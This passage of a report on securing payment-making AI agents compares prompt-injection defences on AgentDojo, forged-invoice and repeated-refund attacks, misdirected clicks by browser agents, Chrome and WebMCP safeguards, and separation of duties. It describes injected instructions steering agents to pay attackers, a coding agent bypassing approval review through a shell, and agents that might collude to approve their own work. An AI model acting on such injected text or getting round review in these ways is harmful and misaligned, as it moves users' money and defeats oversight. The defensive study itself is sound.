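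In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a person at the company that deploys the agent sets the checks by writing one policy for each application. The paper's banking policy allows one transfer per authorization, which expires after 30 seconds. It also marks the recipient as a bound argument, so a recipient that appears only in untrusted text can't receive money.

All of these systems have results on AgentDojo. Xu and colleagues tested CapLite and CaMeL, and Li and colleagues tested CaMeL and ToolFence. The figures in brackets are for the same models without a defence.

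| System and models | Who writes the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite, 15 open models | Fixed code, from the tool schemas | 0% (16.7%) | 29.0% (50.2%) |
| CaMeL, the same 15 models | People, for each tool | 0.1% (16.7%) | 27.2% (50.2%) |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | People, for each tool | 0% (21.2%) | 45.2% (55.2%) |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | A model, for each request | 0% (21.2%) | 62.1% (55.2%) |
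| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | People, for each application | 0% (33.2%) | 75.0% (75.7%) |

The systems can be compared directly only when they use the same model, because stronger models complete more tasks under any defence. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, for example, but in the later tests it ranged from 7% to 56% under attack, depending on the model. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and the worst of them failed in 68% of episodes.

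AgentCap's figures look best, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. Although they fixed the policies before the test and included no rules against particular attacks, a real company wouldn't have a complete list of its customers' requests. Each figure also comes from a single run. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some succeeded just by getting a sentence into the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy had not bound or text that it had not marked as untrusted.

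Model-written rules can fail to stop attacks, though companies might prefer them because they take less work. Xu and colleagues tested three systems that rely on rules written by the agent's own model, and attacks succeeded on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. In one of those systems, Progent, the model writes a policy for each request, and larger models in the same family let more attacks through. Model-written rules can also be too strict. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o, it completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap, partly because its policies blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't foreseen.

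ToolFence suggests that the method can work if a model writes the rules without seeing any untrusted text. In one test with Llama 3.3, the fixed checks on argument values provided most of the security, and removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that approves omitted actions barely changed the attack success rate but lowered task completion from 44.3% to 35.8%, which suggests that this model made the system flexible enough to be useful.

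The approving model can also be a weakness. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the approving model may grant overly broad permissions.

A shop has a small number of tools and the same refund rules for every customer, so it makes sense for a person to write the policy once. Rules written for each request are more attractive for a general assistant, whose tasks nobody can list in advance. But Zhu and Wang's trials give reason for caution even there, because models often failed to identify the exact items a request covered.

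### Losing track of a value

Every provenance check needs a reliable way to trace a value to its source. CaMeL follows the value through a program. Many other systems compare text, which can fail when the model changes it, for example by removing the spaces from an account number Ana wrote. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another defence for agents, reports that rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content both cause problems for checks based on matching.

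*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets out an order for resolving such cases. The software first looks for an exact match in what the user wrote, then in the results of earlier tool calls. It then checks whether the value is a clear transformation of a known one. If the origin of an authority field's value is still unclear, the software gives the value low trust. For less sensitive fields, it can use a model to classify the source.

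A value can also seem more trustworthy after it is copied. Suppose a seller's note contains account 90662, and the assistant saves the number in Ana's address book. If it later looks up the plumber there, the number seems to come from Ana's own records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system in which a value that first arrived in text that tried to prompt an action doesn't become acceptable by appearing elsewhere in the history later. Ana can still authorize the value by stating it herself.

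### An invoice with a new bank account

The hardest case for these systems is common in business. Ana writes, "Pay the plumber's invoice in my inbox." The invoice is for $180 and lists a bank account that neither Ana nor the assistant has seen before. It could be genuine or forged.

Li and colleagues discuss a similar request, in which a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill file. ToolFence can permit a recipient from that file and refuse one from any other message. This stops an attacker whose email tells the assistant to use another account, but not an attacker who has altered the bill. For a new account in the invoice, the systems would respond as follows:

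| Rule | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The account must be on a fixed list (ScopeGate) | Refuses | Refuses |
| The account must be in Ana's message, or she must confirm it (CapLite) | Asks Ana | Asks Ana |
| The account must come from the document she named (ToolFence) | Pays | Pays |
| The account can't come only from untrusted text (AgentCap) | Refuses if the policy marks invoices as untrusted | Refuses if the policy marks invoices as untrusted |

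No rule in the table distinguishes the two invoices, because the account number has the same origin in both. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) acknowledges that its defence has this limit, since it does not try to prevent harm from tampering with a source that the user chose to trust. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that provenance checks can pass a value the user never authorized, because it came from a trusted source. For instance, a trusted address book might return the wrong person when Ana asks to pay "my plumber". The paper proposes also checking the value against the user's intent, but Ana's request contains no account number to compare with the one on the invoice.

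Her description of the document can also mislead the assistant. Xu and colleagues tried a version of CapLite that accepted a record if its name matched a phrase in the user's request. They then planted false records with matching names, and the attack succeeded in 23 of 103 episodes. A record can be named "plumber's invoice" without coming from the plumber. They left this feature out of CapLite, which asks the user instead.

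Asking Ana helps if she knows the right account or will check it, but if her only evidence is the invoice, she will probably see that the two numbers match and approve. People also may not read such prompts carefully. The user can also supply the wrong value herself. In a test of ToolFence's permissions, all five unauthorized calls that got past the full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's request described the attacker's account as belonging to her "new landlord".

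The assistant therefore needs evidence from a source the invoice's sender doesn't control. The plumber might already have a registered account with the bill-paying service, or Ana could call the plumber at a number she had before the invoice arrived. A sensible interface would separate adding a payee from paying one. The assistant could draft the new payee's details but couldn't send money until a process outside the conversation had verified them. This would delay legitimate payments to new payees, but the assistant could still pay established ones immediately.

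### Fifty refunds of $100

A call can pass every check on its values and still be part of a theft. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately. If the ceiling is $100, a manipulated assistant can't refund $5,000 in one call, but it can refund the same total in 50 calls of $100 if enough orders qualify. Idempotency keys don't prevent this because the shop intended each key to identify a different refund.

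A cumulative limit restricts the total the assistant can pay. If the limit is $300, the first three refunds succeed and the software refuses the fourth. With a ceiling of *C* dollars per call, the assistant can pay at most *n* × *C* over *n* calls. A cumulative limit of *L* lowers that maximum to *L* if *L* is smaller than *n* × *C*. In this example, the maximum falls from $5,000 to $300.

Suppose the software has already refunded $200 and two more $100 requests arrive together. If it checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to exactly $300, and the shop pays $400. The software can prevent this by checking the total and reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt, before it contacts the payment system.

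*Token Budgets* (2026) applies this method to what companies spend on running models. Before each call, the software subtracts the most the call could cost from the budget, or refuses the call if too little remains. After a successful call, it returns any unspent amount to the budget. The method carries over easily to refunds because the software knows the exact amount beforehand.

If a refund times out, the shop doesn't know whether to return the reserved money to the budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, counts an uncertain operation at its maximum cost when it has no better measurement. ToolFence similarly keeps a reservation in place until someone finds out what happened. Under the $300 limit, the shop might refuse Ana a legitimate fourth refund of $100 while it checks whether the third went through. If it released the money instead, it would risk exceeding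 the limit.

Limits must also hold when agents share work or submit invalid amounts. Sikaroudi's Concordat library lets one agent give part of its budget to another and subtracts that amount from the first agent's budget, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $300 could have handed over −$100 and ended up with $400. The next version required every amount to be finite and at least zero, much like ScopeGate's corrected ceiling.

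The shop must also decide what the limit covers. If the $300 limit applies to each conversation, an attacker can get another $300 by starting a new one. Across 1,000 conversations, the possible loss is $300,000. A daily limit for each customer is harder to reset, though an attacker with many accounts can still multiply it. A limit for the whole shop caps the total loss, but an attacker could use it up and leave honest customers without refunds. Once that limit is reached, the shop could send further refund requests to its staff instead of refusing them.

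A spending limit doesn't establish that a particular refund is right. *Agent libOS* states that a budget restricts how much permitted work may run but doesn't authorize the work. If three false claims for $100 each reach the assistant before Ana's $50 claim, a $300 limit will allow all three and block hers.

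## What changes when the agent works through ordinary web pages?

The assistant in Ana's shop acts through tools that its developers wrote. Many other agents, which researchers call computer-use agents, operate a browser much as a person would, looking at a web page and deciding where to click or type. Such an agent could pay Ana's bills on a website that provides no tools for agents.

If Ana has already logged in, the browser attaches her session token to the agent's requests, so the agent automatically gets session-derived identity. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) lists this inherited identity among the assumptions designers should make about browser agents. Although the agent can't pose as another customer, it can press every button that Ana can.

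### Four combinations of identity and action

Suppose Ana's bill-paying service has 10,000 customers. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has what Ana has: a balance of $3,000 and three bills due, totalling $220. The service could set up its assistant in any of these ways:

| | Fixed actions | Open actions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity from the session | The assistant can pay Ana's three bills. At most $220 leaves her account, all of it to registered payees. | The assistant operates Ana's logged-in browser. It can send her $3,000 to anyone, add payees and change her address. |
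| Identity chosen by the model | The assistant supplies a customer number and picks a bill. It can pay every customer's bills, $2.2 million in all, but only to registered payees. | The assistant operates an employee's browser and can open any customer's account. It can send $30 million to anyone. |

The worst possible total loss is the number of accounts the model can reach multiplied by the worst loss on each. Taking identity from the session cuts the number of accounts from 10,000 to one. Fixing the set of actions the model can take cuts the worst loss on each account from $3,000 to $220 and prevents money from going to strangers. Each measure reduces only one of the two factors, so a designer who wants to reduce both needs both measures.

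An agent in Ana's browser isn't limited to a fixed set of actions, and the browser can also weaken the limit on identity. The agent can click the menu on the shop's page that switches between Ana's three accounts, and it can visit other sites where she is logged in, such as her email. The server still takes the identity from a verified login, but the model now influences which login and account are used.

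### Why a click is hard to authorize

A tool call such as refund_order(812, 50) contains the action and its values, so a program can compare the refund of 50 with the price of the order. A click contains only a position on the screen, such as 640 pixels across and 380 down. The program can't apply a rule about refunds to a click until it works out what the page shows at that position.

Several parties may have contributed to that page. The shop supplied the buttons, a seller wrote the note on order 812, and an advertiser made the banner beside it. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of damage that outsiders' content can do. It can change what the agent decides to do, or it can mislead the agent about where the right button is without changing that decision. Software that reviews only the agent's decisions will miss the second kind, in which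 the agent clicks in the wrong place.

They demonstrated a misdirected click on CaMeL-CUA, which adapts the ideas behind CaMeL to agents that use screens (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*). CaMeL-CUA writes a program for the whole task before it reads any untrusted content, so nothing on a page can add a step. But the program still relies on a model that sees the page to locate each button. The test task was to upvote a particular forum post. In four of five runs, content planted on the page caused the agent to downvote a different post, although the program was unchanged and still specified the upvote.

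Five runs of one task show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere. If it worked repeatedly, the consequences could be serious. Choudhary and colleagues prove that an attacker who can determine the outcome of every step can lead the agent through any finite sequence of actions the site allows. On Ana's bill page, such an attacker could make the agent add a payee and then pay it.

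Foerster and colleagues warn of another weakness, which they call branch steering. A plan written in advance needs branches for the different things a page might show, and false content can make the agent take the branch an attacker prefers. The agent might end up on a malicious website while still following its plan.

A correct check can also go out of date, even without an attacker. Suppose software confirms that the button at one spot on the page pays Ana's $40 phone bill. Before the click, the page adds a new bill at the top and everything moves down a row, so clicking the same spot now pays a $120 electricity bill.

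The site's server is better placed to check a transaction, because the request that reaches it usually contains the actual payee and amount. But the server generally can't tell whether Ana or her agent pressed the button, so it lets the agent do whatever Ana may do. People may also follow limits that the server doesn't enforce. InfoQ (2026) reports that a browser agent can expose gaps in permissions that human judgment had masked. For example, a shop's refund page might accept any amount because every employee knows to ask a manager about large ones.

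### Choosing one action at a time

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues built, keeps untrusted content away from both the model that chooses the action and the model that finds the button. Suppose Ana asks her agent to request a refund for order 812 and to copy the seller's note into the box marked "Reason". The agent would type the note like this:

1. Ordinary software covers the untrusted parts of the page with numbered blocks. The seller's note becomes block 7. A label on the block gives its type and approximate length, but none of its words.
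2. A planning model reads Ana's request and the covered page. It writes a short program for the next action only: get the text of block 7 and type it into the Reason box.
3. The software checks the program and fixes it. A separate model then sees block 7 and the program's question about it, and returns an answer of the type the program specified.
4. A third model, which sees only the covered page, finds the Reason box. It doesn't receive the text that will go there.
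5. The software checks that the chosen position really is an editable box and that the page hasn't changed. It then inserts the note.
6. The software covers the new page, and the planning model chooses the next action.

The type of an answer determines how the program can use it. A number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list can select between alternatives that the program already contains. The program handles free text only through an opaque reference. It can compare the text with a fixed phrase, type it into a box or include it in the final reply to Ana, but can't use it to identify a button. If the seller's note contains an instruction, the agent copies it into the Reason box with the rest of the note.

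The check in step 5 compares the page's address, the covered screenshot and the positions of the blocks with the versions the planning model used. It also compares the contents of any block the program asked about. This would catch the bill list that moved down a row. It could miss a change inside a block the program never asked about. If the payee's name is covered and the program presses the site's own "Confirm payment" button without asking about the name, the check might miss a different name of similar length. A sensible rule for payments would require the program to compare the payee and amount with Ana's request before it presses anything.

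Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks on Secure-CUA. Their case for its security is a proof, which assumes that the software works correctly, the third model finds the right button on the covered page, and the software covers everything an attacker controls. To satisfy the last assumption, people had to write 231 labelling rules for the four websites in the study, including 123 for a shop's administration pages. If a rule missed the seller's note, the planning model would read the note.

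The proof also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, so Secure-CUA would enter a forged invoice's account number in the correct field. False content can still determine which of the program's branches runs, so the design limits branch steering but doesn't eliminate it.

To measure usefulness, Choudhary and colleagues took 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a site for programmers. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task five times with each system, and no run included an attack. The averages were:

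| | Ordinary browser agent | CaMeL-CUA | Secure-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 55.1% | 13.2% | 53.6% |
| Time per task | 141 seconds | 408 seconds | 426 seconds |
| Tokens per task | 375,000 | 182,000 | 414,000 |

Secure-CUA's average completion rate was only 1.6 percentage points below the ordinary agent's, but results varied widely. With Secure-CUA, Gemini's completion rate on the administration tasks rose by 20.4 points, while Claude's rate on one site fell by 13.4 points. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among several models helps on crowded pages.

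CaMeL-CUA probably did badly because it can't revise its plan when a page differs from what the plan assumed. It also used an older planning model, GPT-5, in every run, which may account for some of the difference. The completion rates count both giving up and buying the wrong item as failures, though a customer would want to know which happened. Even the ordinary agent failed in almost half its runs.

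Secure-CUA accepts only a few types of action, including clicking, typing, pressing a key and scrolling. These restrict the agent less than the bill-paying tool's fixed set of actions, because a click can land on almost any control on the site. The software blocks clicks that would leave the site, but within it the agent can do nearly as much as an ordinary agent. If the planning model misunderstands Ana and plans to send $3,000, the design will help it find the button to do so. Choudhary and colleagues therefore describe systems that restrict an agent's authority as a complement to theirs.

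### What the browser can restrict

A browser maker can limit an agent without any help from the websites it visits. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google does this for the Gemini agent in Chrome. One limit restricts the agent to origins (roughly, individual websites) that are relevant to its task. A gatekeeping component that doesn't see web content decides which origins are relevant. The full design has one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. The first version had only the second list.

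If Ana asks for a refund from the shop, an origin limit should keep the agent away from her bank. It also hides advertisements from unrelated origins. But the seller's note is part of the shop's own page, so the agent can still read it. The agent can also press any of the shop's buttons. When the task is to pay a bill at the bank, the bank has to be on the list of allowed origins.

A separate model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the raw web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. Parker doesn't specify whether the description includes the payee and the amount. If it leaves them out, the critic could still reject a payment when Ana asked for a weather forecast, but it would have difficulty recognizing a payment to the wrong company when she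 asked to pay a bill.

Chrome also requires Ana's confirmation at certain points, and these checks vary in strength:

- Before the agent opens a sensitive site, such as a bank, Chrome compares the address with a fixed list. The model's reasoning can't change the result, though a site missing from the list gets no such protection.
- Before the agent signs in with a saved password, Chrome asks Ana. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
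- Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and get Ana's permission or have her complete the step herself.

The wording for purchases is weaker than for banks, probably because Chrome has to recognize a purchase before it can ask about it. Chrome can easily compare a site's address with a list, but a final payment button can have any label and appear on any shop's page. If Ana is already logged in to a shop that isn't on the list, her protection depends on Chrome recognizing that button and on her reading the request before agreeing.

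Google tests these defences with automated attacks and tracks how many succeed, but Parker publishes no success rate. He calls prompt injection an open challenge and presents the layers as a way to make attacks difficult and costly. Google Cloud promises business customers that the same critic will veto a hijacked action "instantly". Without a published measurement, it is safer to plan around Parker's more modest claim.

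### Tools that a website declares

WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let websites describe their functions to agents directly, which would remove some of the difficulty with clicks. A shop's developer could register a tool named request_refund, with a description and a schema for the order number and reason. An agent in Ana's browser could then call the tool instead of searching the page for the right button. Google (2026) advises developers to give each tool a single function, which resembles the preference for specific tools over general ones.

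A declared tool can make a request easier to check because the call contains an order number instead of a screen position. It also removes one way to misdirect a click. Google (2026) claims in its overview of WebMCP that declared tools make agents more accurate, but gives no figures.

That overview, which Google updated on October 7, 2026, still describes WebMCP as a proposed standard that may change. Chrome has offered it since version 149 through an origin trial, which lets website owners sign up for an experimental feature. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* lists tool usage and delay among the trial's planned measurements, but neither would measure how well declared tools withstand an attacker.

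Other browser makers have not committed to the proposal. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records discussions of it by the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. According to these discussions, WebKit, the project behind Apple's Safari, opposes the proposal, and Mozilla is watching with interest. The WebDX Community Group's *document.modelContext*, a guide to browser support, rates the proposal very unlikely to become a standard feature of all major browsers in its current form. Several participants at a June meeting wanted to move the work into a formal working group, according to minutes from the W3C (2026).

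If a shop adopts WebMCP, its developers choose which tools exist and what each one does. Other websites can't use the tools by default, but Google (2026) explains in its security advice how to open a tool to particular origins. Developers can also have a tool prompt the user for confirmation while it runs, though Google lists how to manage consent between several parties as an unsettled question.

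Developers can also label a tool as read-only, or label its results as untrusted. These labels are hints whose effect depends on the agent's software, and they could be false. The documentation for agent-browser, browser-control software for agents, warns that its site filters can't prevent a page from giving a false description of what a tool does. For example, a dishonest shop could put a read-only label on a tool that places orders. Google (2026) tells people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its labels or description clearly indicate otherwise. This helps when an honest site has forgotten a label, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest site that supplies a false one.

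WebMCP also doesn't let the developers force an agent to use the tools. Google presents them as an addition to the ordinary page, which keeps its buttons and forms. Suppose the shop's refund tool refuses amounts above $100, but its refund form accepts up to $500. An agent that can use both can request $500. Adding a tool therefore never reduces what an agent can do if it can already click through the page, and a carelessly designed one could increase it.

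According to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, the tools also run as scripts in the page, not on the shop's server. The $100 limit has to be on the server so that it applies to both the tool and the form. A confirmation request inside the tool covers only refunds made through the tool, so the server should require the same confirmation for refunds made through the form.

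Participants in the W3C discussions disagreed about how much of this is WebMCP's responsibility. Dominic Farolino of Google argued that agents already use websites and mix data between them, so the problem should be fixed in agents and browsers rather than in a feature for individual pages. Matthew Atkinson replied that building agents into the web platform before solving these problems would make them worse. Another reviewer complained that the proposal leaves many questions about authorization unanswered, and the group wondered what should happen when an agent reaches a login prompt.

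Farolino seems right that a feature inside a page can't control an agent that also operates the browser around it, so WebMCP alone can't restrict Ana's agent to fixed actions. The agent's maker would have to switch off clicking and typing on a site and leave only the declared tools. Ana could then use the agent only on sites whose developers had declared the tools she needs, and she would lose the agent's main attraction, which is that it can work on any page.

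## How do payment systems stop one component from moving money alone?

Whether an agent uses a shop's tools or its web pages, some piece of software holds the credential that moves the money. The checks on accounts and amounts also run in software, and an attacker who takes over that software can skip them. Businesses had the same problem with employees long before they used language models. They usually address it with separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person or component can complete it alone.

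### Controls that predate language models

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that computer security research had favoured the military's need for secrecy over companies' need for correct records. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published after a workshop that October, summarizes Clark and Wilson's policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

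A well-formed transaction changes records only through programs that keep them consistent. Similarly, bookkeepers record every sum in both the account it leaves and the account it reaches, so a clerk who alters only one entry leaves the books unbalanced. The refund tool in Ana's shop would meet this standard if, in a single step, it took $50 from the shop's cash and added $50 to the total refunded on order 812, and if the model could not edit either record any other way.

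Consistent records can still be false. The tool could record a refund correctly even though Ana's parcel had arrived. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to make records match what happens outside the computer. In a purchase, one employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes the payment. An employee who invents a supplier then can't get money out unless a colleague also falsely records a delivery.

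Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Under this control, organizations identify which duties need separating and grant system access accordingly. In payments, the most familiar form is the preparer-and-approver rule. One employee enters the payee and the amount, a second approves them, and the software does not accept both steps from the same login.

European Union rules in force since 2019 also tie a customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and the payee. Her bank generally has to verify her in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The resulting code becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes. If Ana approves $180 for Brook Plumbing, nobody can use her code to send $1,800 or to pay someone else.

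### Dividing Ana's refund among four components

A shop could divide a refund in much the same way:

1. The model proposes a $50 refund on order 812.
2. A policy service checks the proposal against the shop's rules, as ScopeGate does, and signs an approval.
3. A payment service, which alone holds the payment credential, verifies the signature and pays.
4. A ledger records the proposal, the approval and the payment. The other components can add entries but can't change old ones.

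The model never touches the credential, and the policy service can't use it. But an attacker who took over a single component could still do a lot:

| Component | What an attacker who controlled only this component could do |
|---|---|
| Model | Request any refund, and get those the rules allow |
| Policy service | Invent a request, sign an approval for it and have the payment service pay |
| Payment service | Pay anyone the credential can reach, without an approval |
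| Ledger | Hide or invent records, but make no payment directly |

The design limits the model well, but two of the other components can each move money alone. The ledger can also contribute to a bad payment if the policy service uses it to look up earlier refunds. If an attacker deleted the record of Ana's first refund, the policy service would approve a second one on request.

The shop could close the two larger gaps by having its bank require a signature from each of the two services on every payment, with both signatures covering the same payee and amount. An attacker would then need to control both services. The two services together could still pay a thief without any request from the assistant. The shop would also have to trust the bank, which can still move the money by itself.

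More simply, the payment provider can restrict the shop's credential to refunds onto the original card, up to the original price. The payment service could still issue refunds alone, but it couldn't send the money to a stranger. The payment service could also require evidence that the policy service can't produce, such as a signed record of what Ana authorized, called a mandate.

### When one administrator controls several components

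Two signatures provide little protection if one administrator can install new software on both signing services. That administrator could make both services sign a payment, and the bank would have no way to know that one person was responsible.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose a method for finding such cases. They group components into the same trust domain if one party administers them, updates them or holds their keys, or if an attacker who compromised one would have the others too. The analyst then lists every route to the payment, including software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides. A group of domains *X* can cause the payment if it includes every domain needed by at least one route *w*, written Req(*w*) ⊆ *X*. The groups that matter most are those that could no longer cause the payment if any member were removed.

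In Ana's shop, the ordinary route needs signatures from both services, but the update route needs only the administrator, who can therefore move the money alone.

One example is an AI agent that transfers money through a policy service, a final boundary that accepts or refuses the transfer, and a ledger. If one domain controls everything, it can post the transfer alone. If an independent party runs the boundary and controls its updates and recovery, the transfer requires both domains to take part. Both versions have the same number of components and the same ordinary sequence of steps, so a workflow diagram wouldn't show the difference.

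In another example, any two of three employees can approve a payment. A team that can recover all three employees' credentials can supply both approvals itself. If the employees control their credentials independently and a separate service releases the payment, moving the money always requires two employees and that service.

Wu and colleagues also list ways in which someone could defeat a check without breaking into it. Applied to the policy service, they would be:

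- Changing the rule, for example by raising the refund ceiling from $100 to $10,000.
- Supplying every fact the rule depends on. If the policy service approves a refund whenever the shop's application reports a lost parcel, whoever controls the application controls the approval.
- Switching the check off while payments continue.
- Using a route that avoids the check, such as an old refund page for emergencies.

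The second method is easy to miss because it doesn't change the number of parties a signature needs. Wu and colleagues compare two versions of a hardware security module, a device that guards a signing key. In one, the device signs whenever the client software sends the right credentials and approvals. In the other, it also requires a condition that the device's own controller must satisfy. Both versions need the client and the device to produce a signature, but only the second adds an independent judgment.

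These are worked examples, not observations of deployed payment systems. An analyst who overlooks a maintenance login will get a falsely reassuring result. The three researchers work for Havenlon, a security company, and also applied the method to its protocol. The ordinary route needed five domains, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three, so it seems worth analysing recovery procedures as carefully as the payment itself.

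### Counting the participants an action needs

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to measure real software. Its introductory example is a bank that compensates a client. A case handler who can use the payment system directly can make the payment alone. If the case handler can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the smallest group that can make the payment has two members.

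They wrote a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each setting of an agent, they determined which outcomes were possible and how many participants the smallest sufficient group had. A participant could be the person using the agent, the agent itself or another model that reviews its actions. They tested 13 settings of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Some of the results were:

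| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes, out of 599 | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 2.84 |

Full access let Codex achieve only two more outcomes than the setting that asks for approval, but it raised the share of listed outcomes that Codex could achieve alone from 53% to 100%. A company that considered only which outcomes Codex could achieve, and not whether it could achieve them alone, would see little difference between the two settings.

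OpenCode's plan mode stops the main agent from editing files with its usual tool, but the agent can still change them through the shell, as Takashita's agent could. The restriction therefore changed neither figure. Gemini's plan mode also removed the shell, which cut the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Adding an agent can also make a system less safe. Chen and colleagues distinguish replication, where a new participant can do the same things alone, from separation, where the action also requires the new participant. Helper agents that Codex starts inherit the main agent's permissions, so each one adds another way to take the same actions. If Ana's shop gave a second refund agent its own copy of the payment credential, two components could each move money alone. The second agent would be a check only if the bank required both agents to approve a payment.

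The agent could also bypass some approval steps. Codex reviewed certain deletion commands, but the agent could open a permitted shell and send the same command into it without another review. This let the agent delete files inside the project folder alone. It still needed a reviewer to delete files outside the folder, because the sandbox limits what any program the agent starts can reach and blocked the deletion. For a shop, this is another reason to put the approval check in the payment service instead of the refund tool.

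If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the true number of participants could be lower than they report. The average also gives every outcome the same weight, which would be misleading for payments. A system could average 1.9 across hundreds of outcomes even if one component alone could send the whole balance to a stranger. For that outcome, the shop needs to know the size of the smallest group that could cause it.

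### An experiment with privileged agents

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how well divided duties withstand attacks, which neither method measures. The test used an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. These roles correspond closely to the shop's four components, though the test involved no money.

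The benchmark had 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, and commands disguised to get past the rules. Jing added protections in stages and counted how many of the 117 disguised commands that could actually run got through:

| Protection | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
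| The same, with a check that the file is the approved one | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The full arrangement of roles still let almost a third of these commands through. The last large drop came from the sandbox, which limits what a command can reach even if the gate wrongly approves it. Restricting the shop's payment credential to the original card would work similarly, because the limit would hold even if the policy service signed a bad approval.

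The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran a subset of the commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, or 7.6%. The model had not predicted any of those five, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they appear. One of the five deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. Running 88 commands both with and without the sandbox gave better evidence. Every command that ran with the sandbox also ran without it, as did 45 others.

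The extra security made the agent somewhat less useful, because the complete system blocked 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%, 95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed writing in fewer places than the gate's rules did. A shop would have the same problem if its policy service approved refunds up to $100 but its payment credential allowed only $80.

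The ledger also lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight. A lost record could lead a shop to issue the same refund twice. Making the programs write one at a time eliminated the loss in later tests, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

Jing also tried a simpler alternative, a written instruction telling Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. In a sample of 59 disguised commands, between 89.8% and 100% got through, depending on the model.

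For those figures, Jing assumed that someone would grant every request for approval, so a model that followed the instruction and asked counted as having let the command through. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls, including calls about harmless tasks. Jing made the same assumption for the gate, so the comparison with 7.7% is still useful, although the two samples differed. It suggests how much protection would remain if the approver agreed to everything.

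All the results come from one researcher's own system on one computer. Separating roles for security seems sound, but this experiment can't show how much it would help in a payment system.

### Why two agents may not be independent approvers

A company might want to use language models for both the preparer's and the approver's jobs. Jing notes that Microsoft's guidance on AI agents mentions this arrangement in financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

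How much the second agent helps depends on how often it fails on the same refunds as the first. The chance that a manipulated refund gets past both is the chance that the first agent accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it given that the first did. Suppose a malicious seller's note fools each agent 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the note fools both 1% of the time, but if every note that fools the first agent also fools the second, that rises to 10%, so the second agent adds no protection.

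Two agents that read the same note are probably closer to the second case, since the attacker needs only one text that works on both. Using models from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the hotel trials by Baig and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both obeyed the false system order every time, so requiring approval from both would not have protected a shop against that message.

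Even if the approving agent never sees the note, the refund agent's summary can pass on the note's false claim. The refund agent might write that the courier had confirmed the loss, and the approving agent would have reason to trust that summary. Agents that can send requests to each other can also end up approving their own work indirectly. Jing quotes a warning about this from an industry analysis but didn't test agents that collude.

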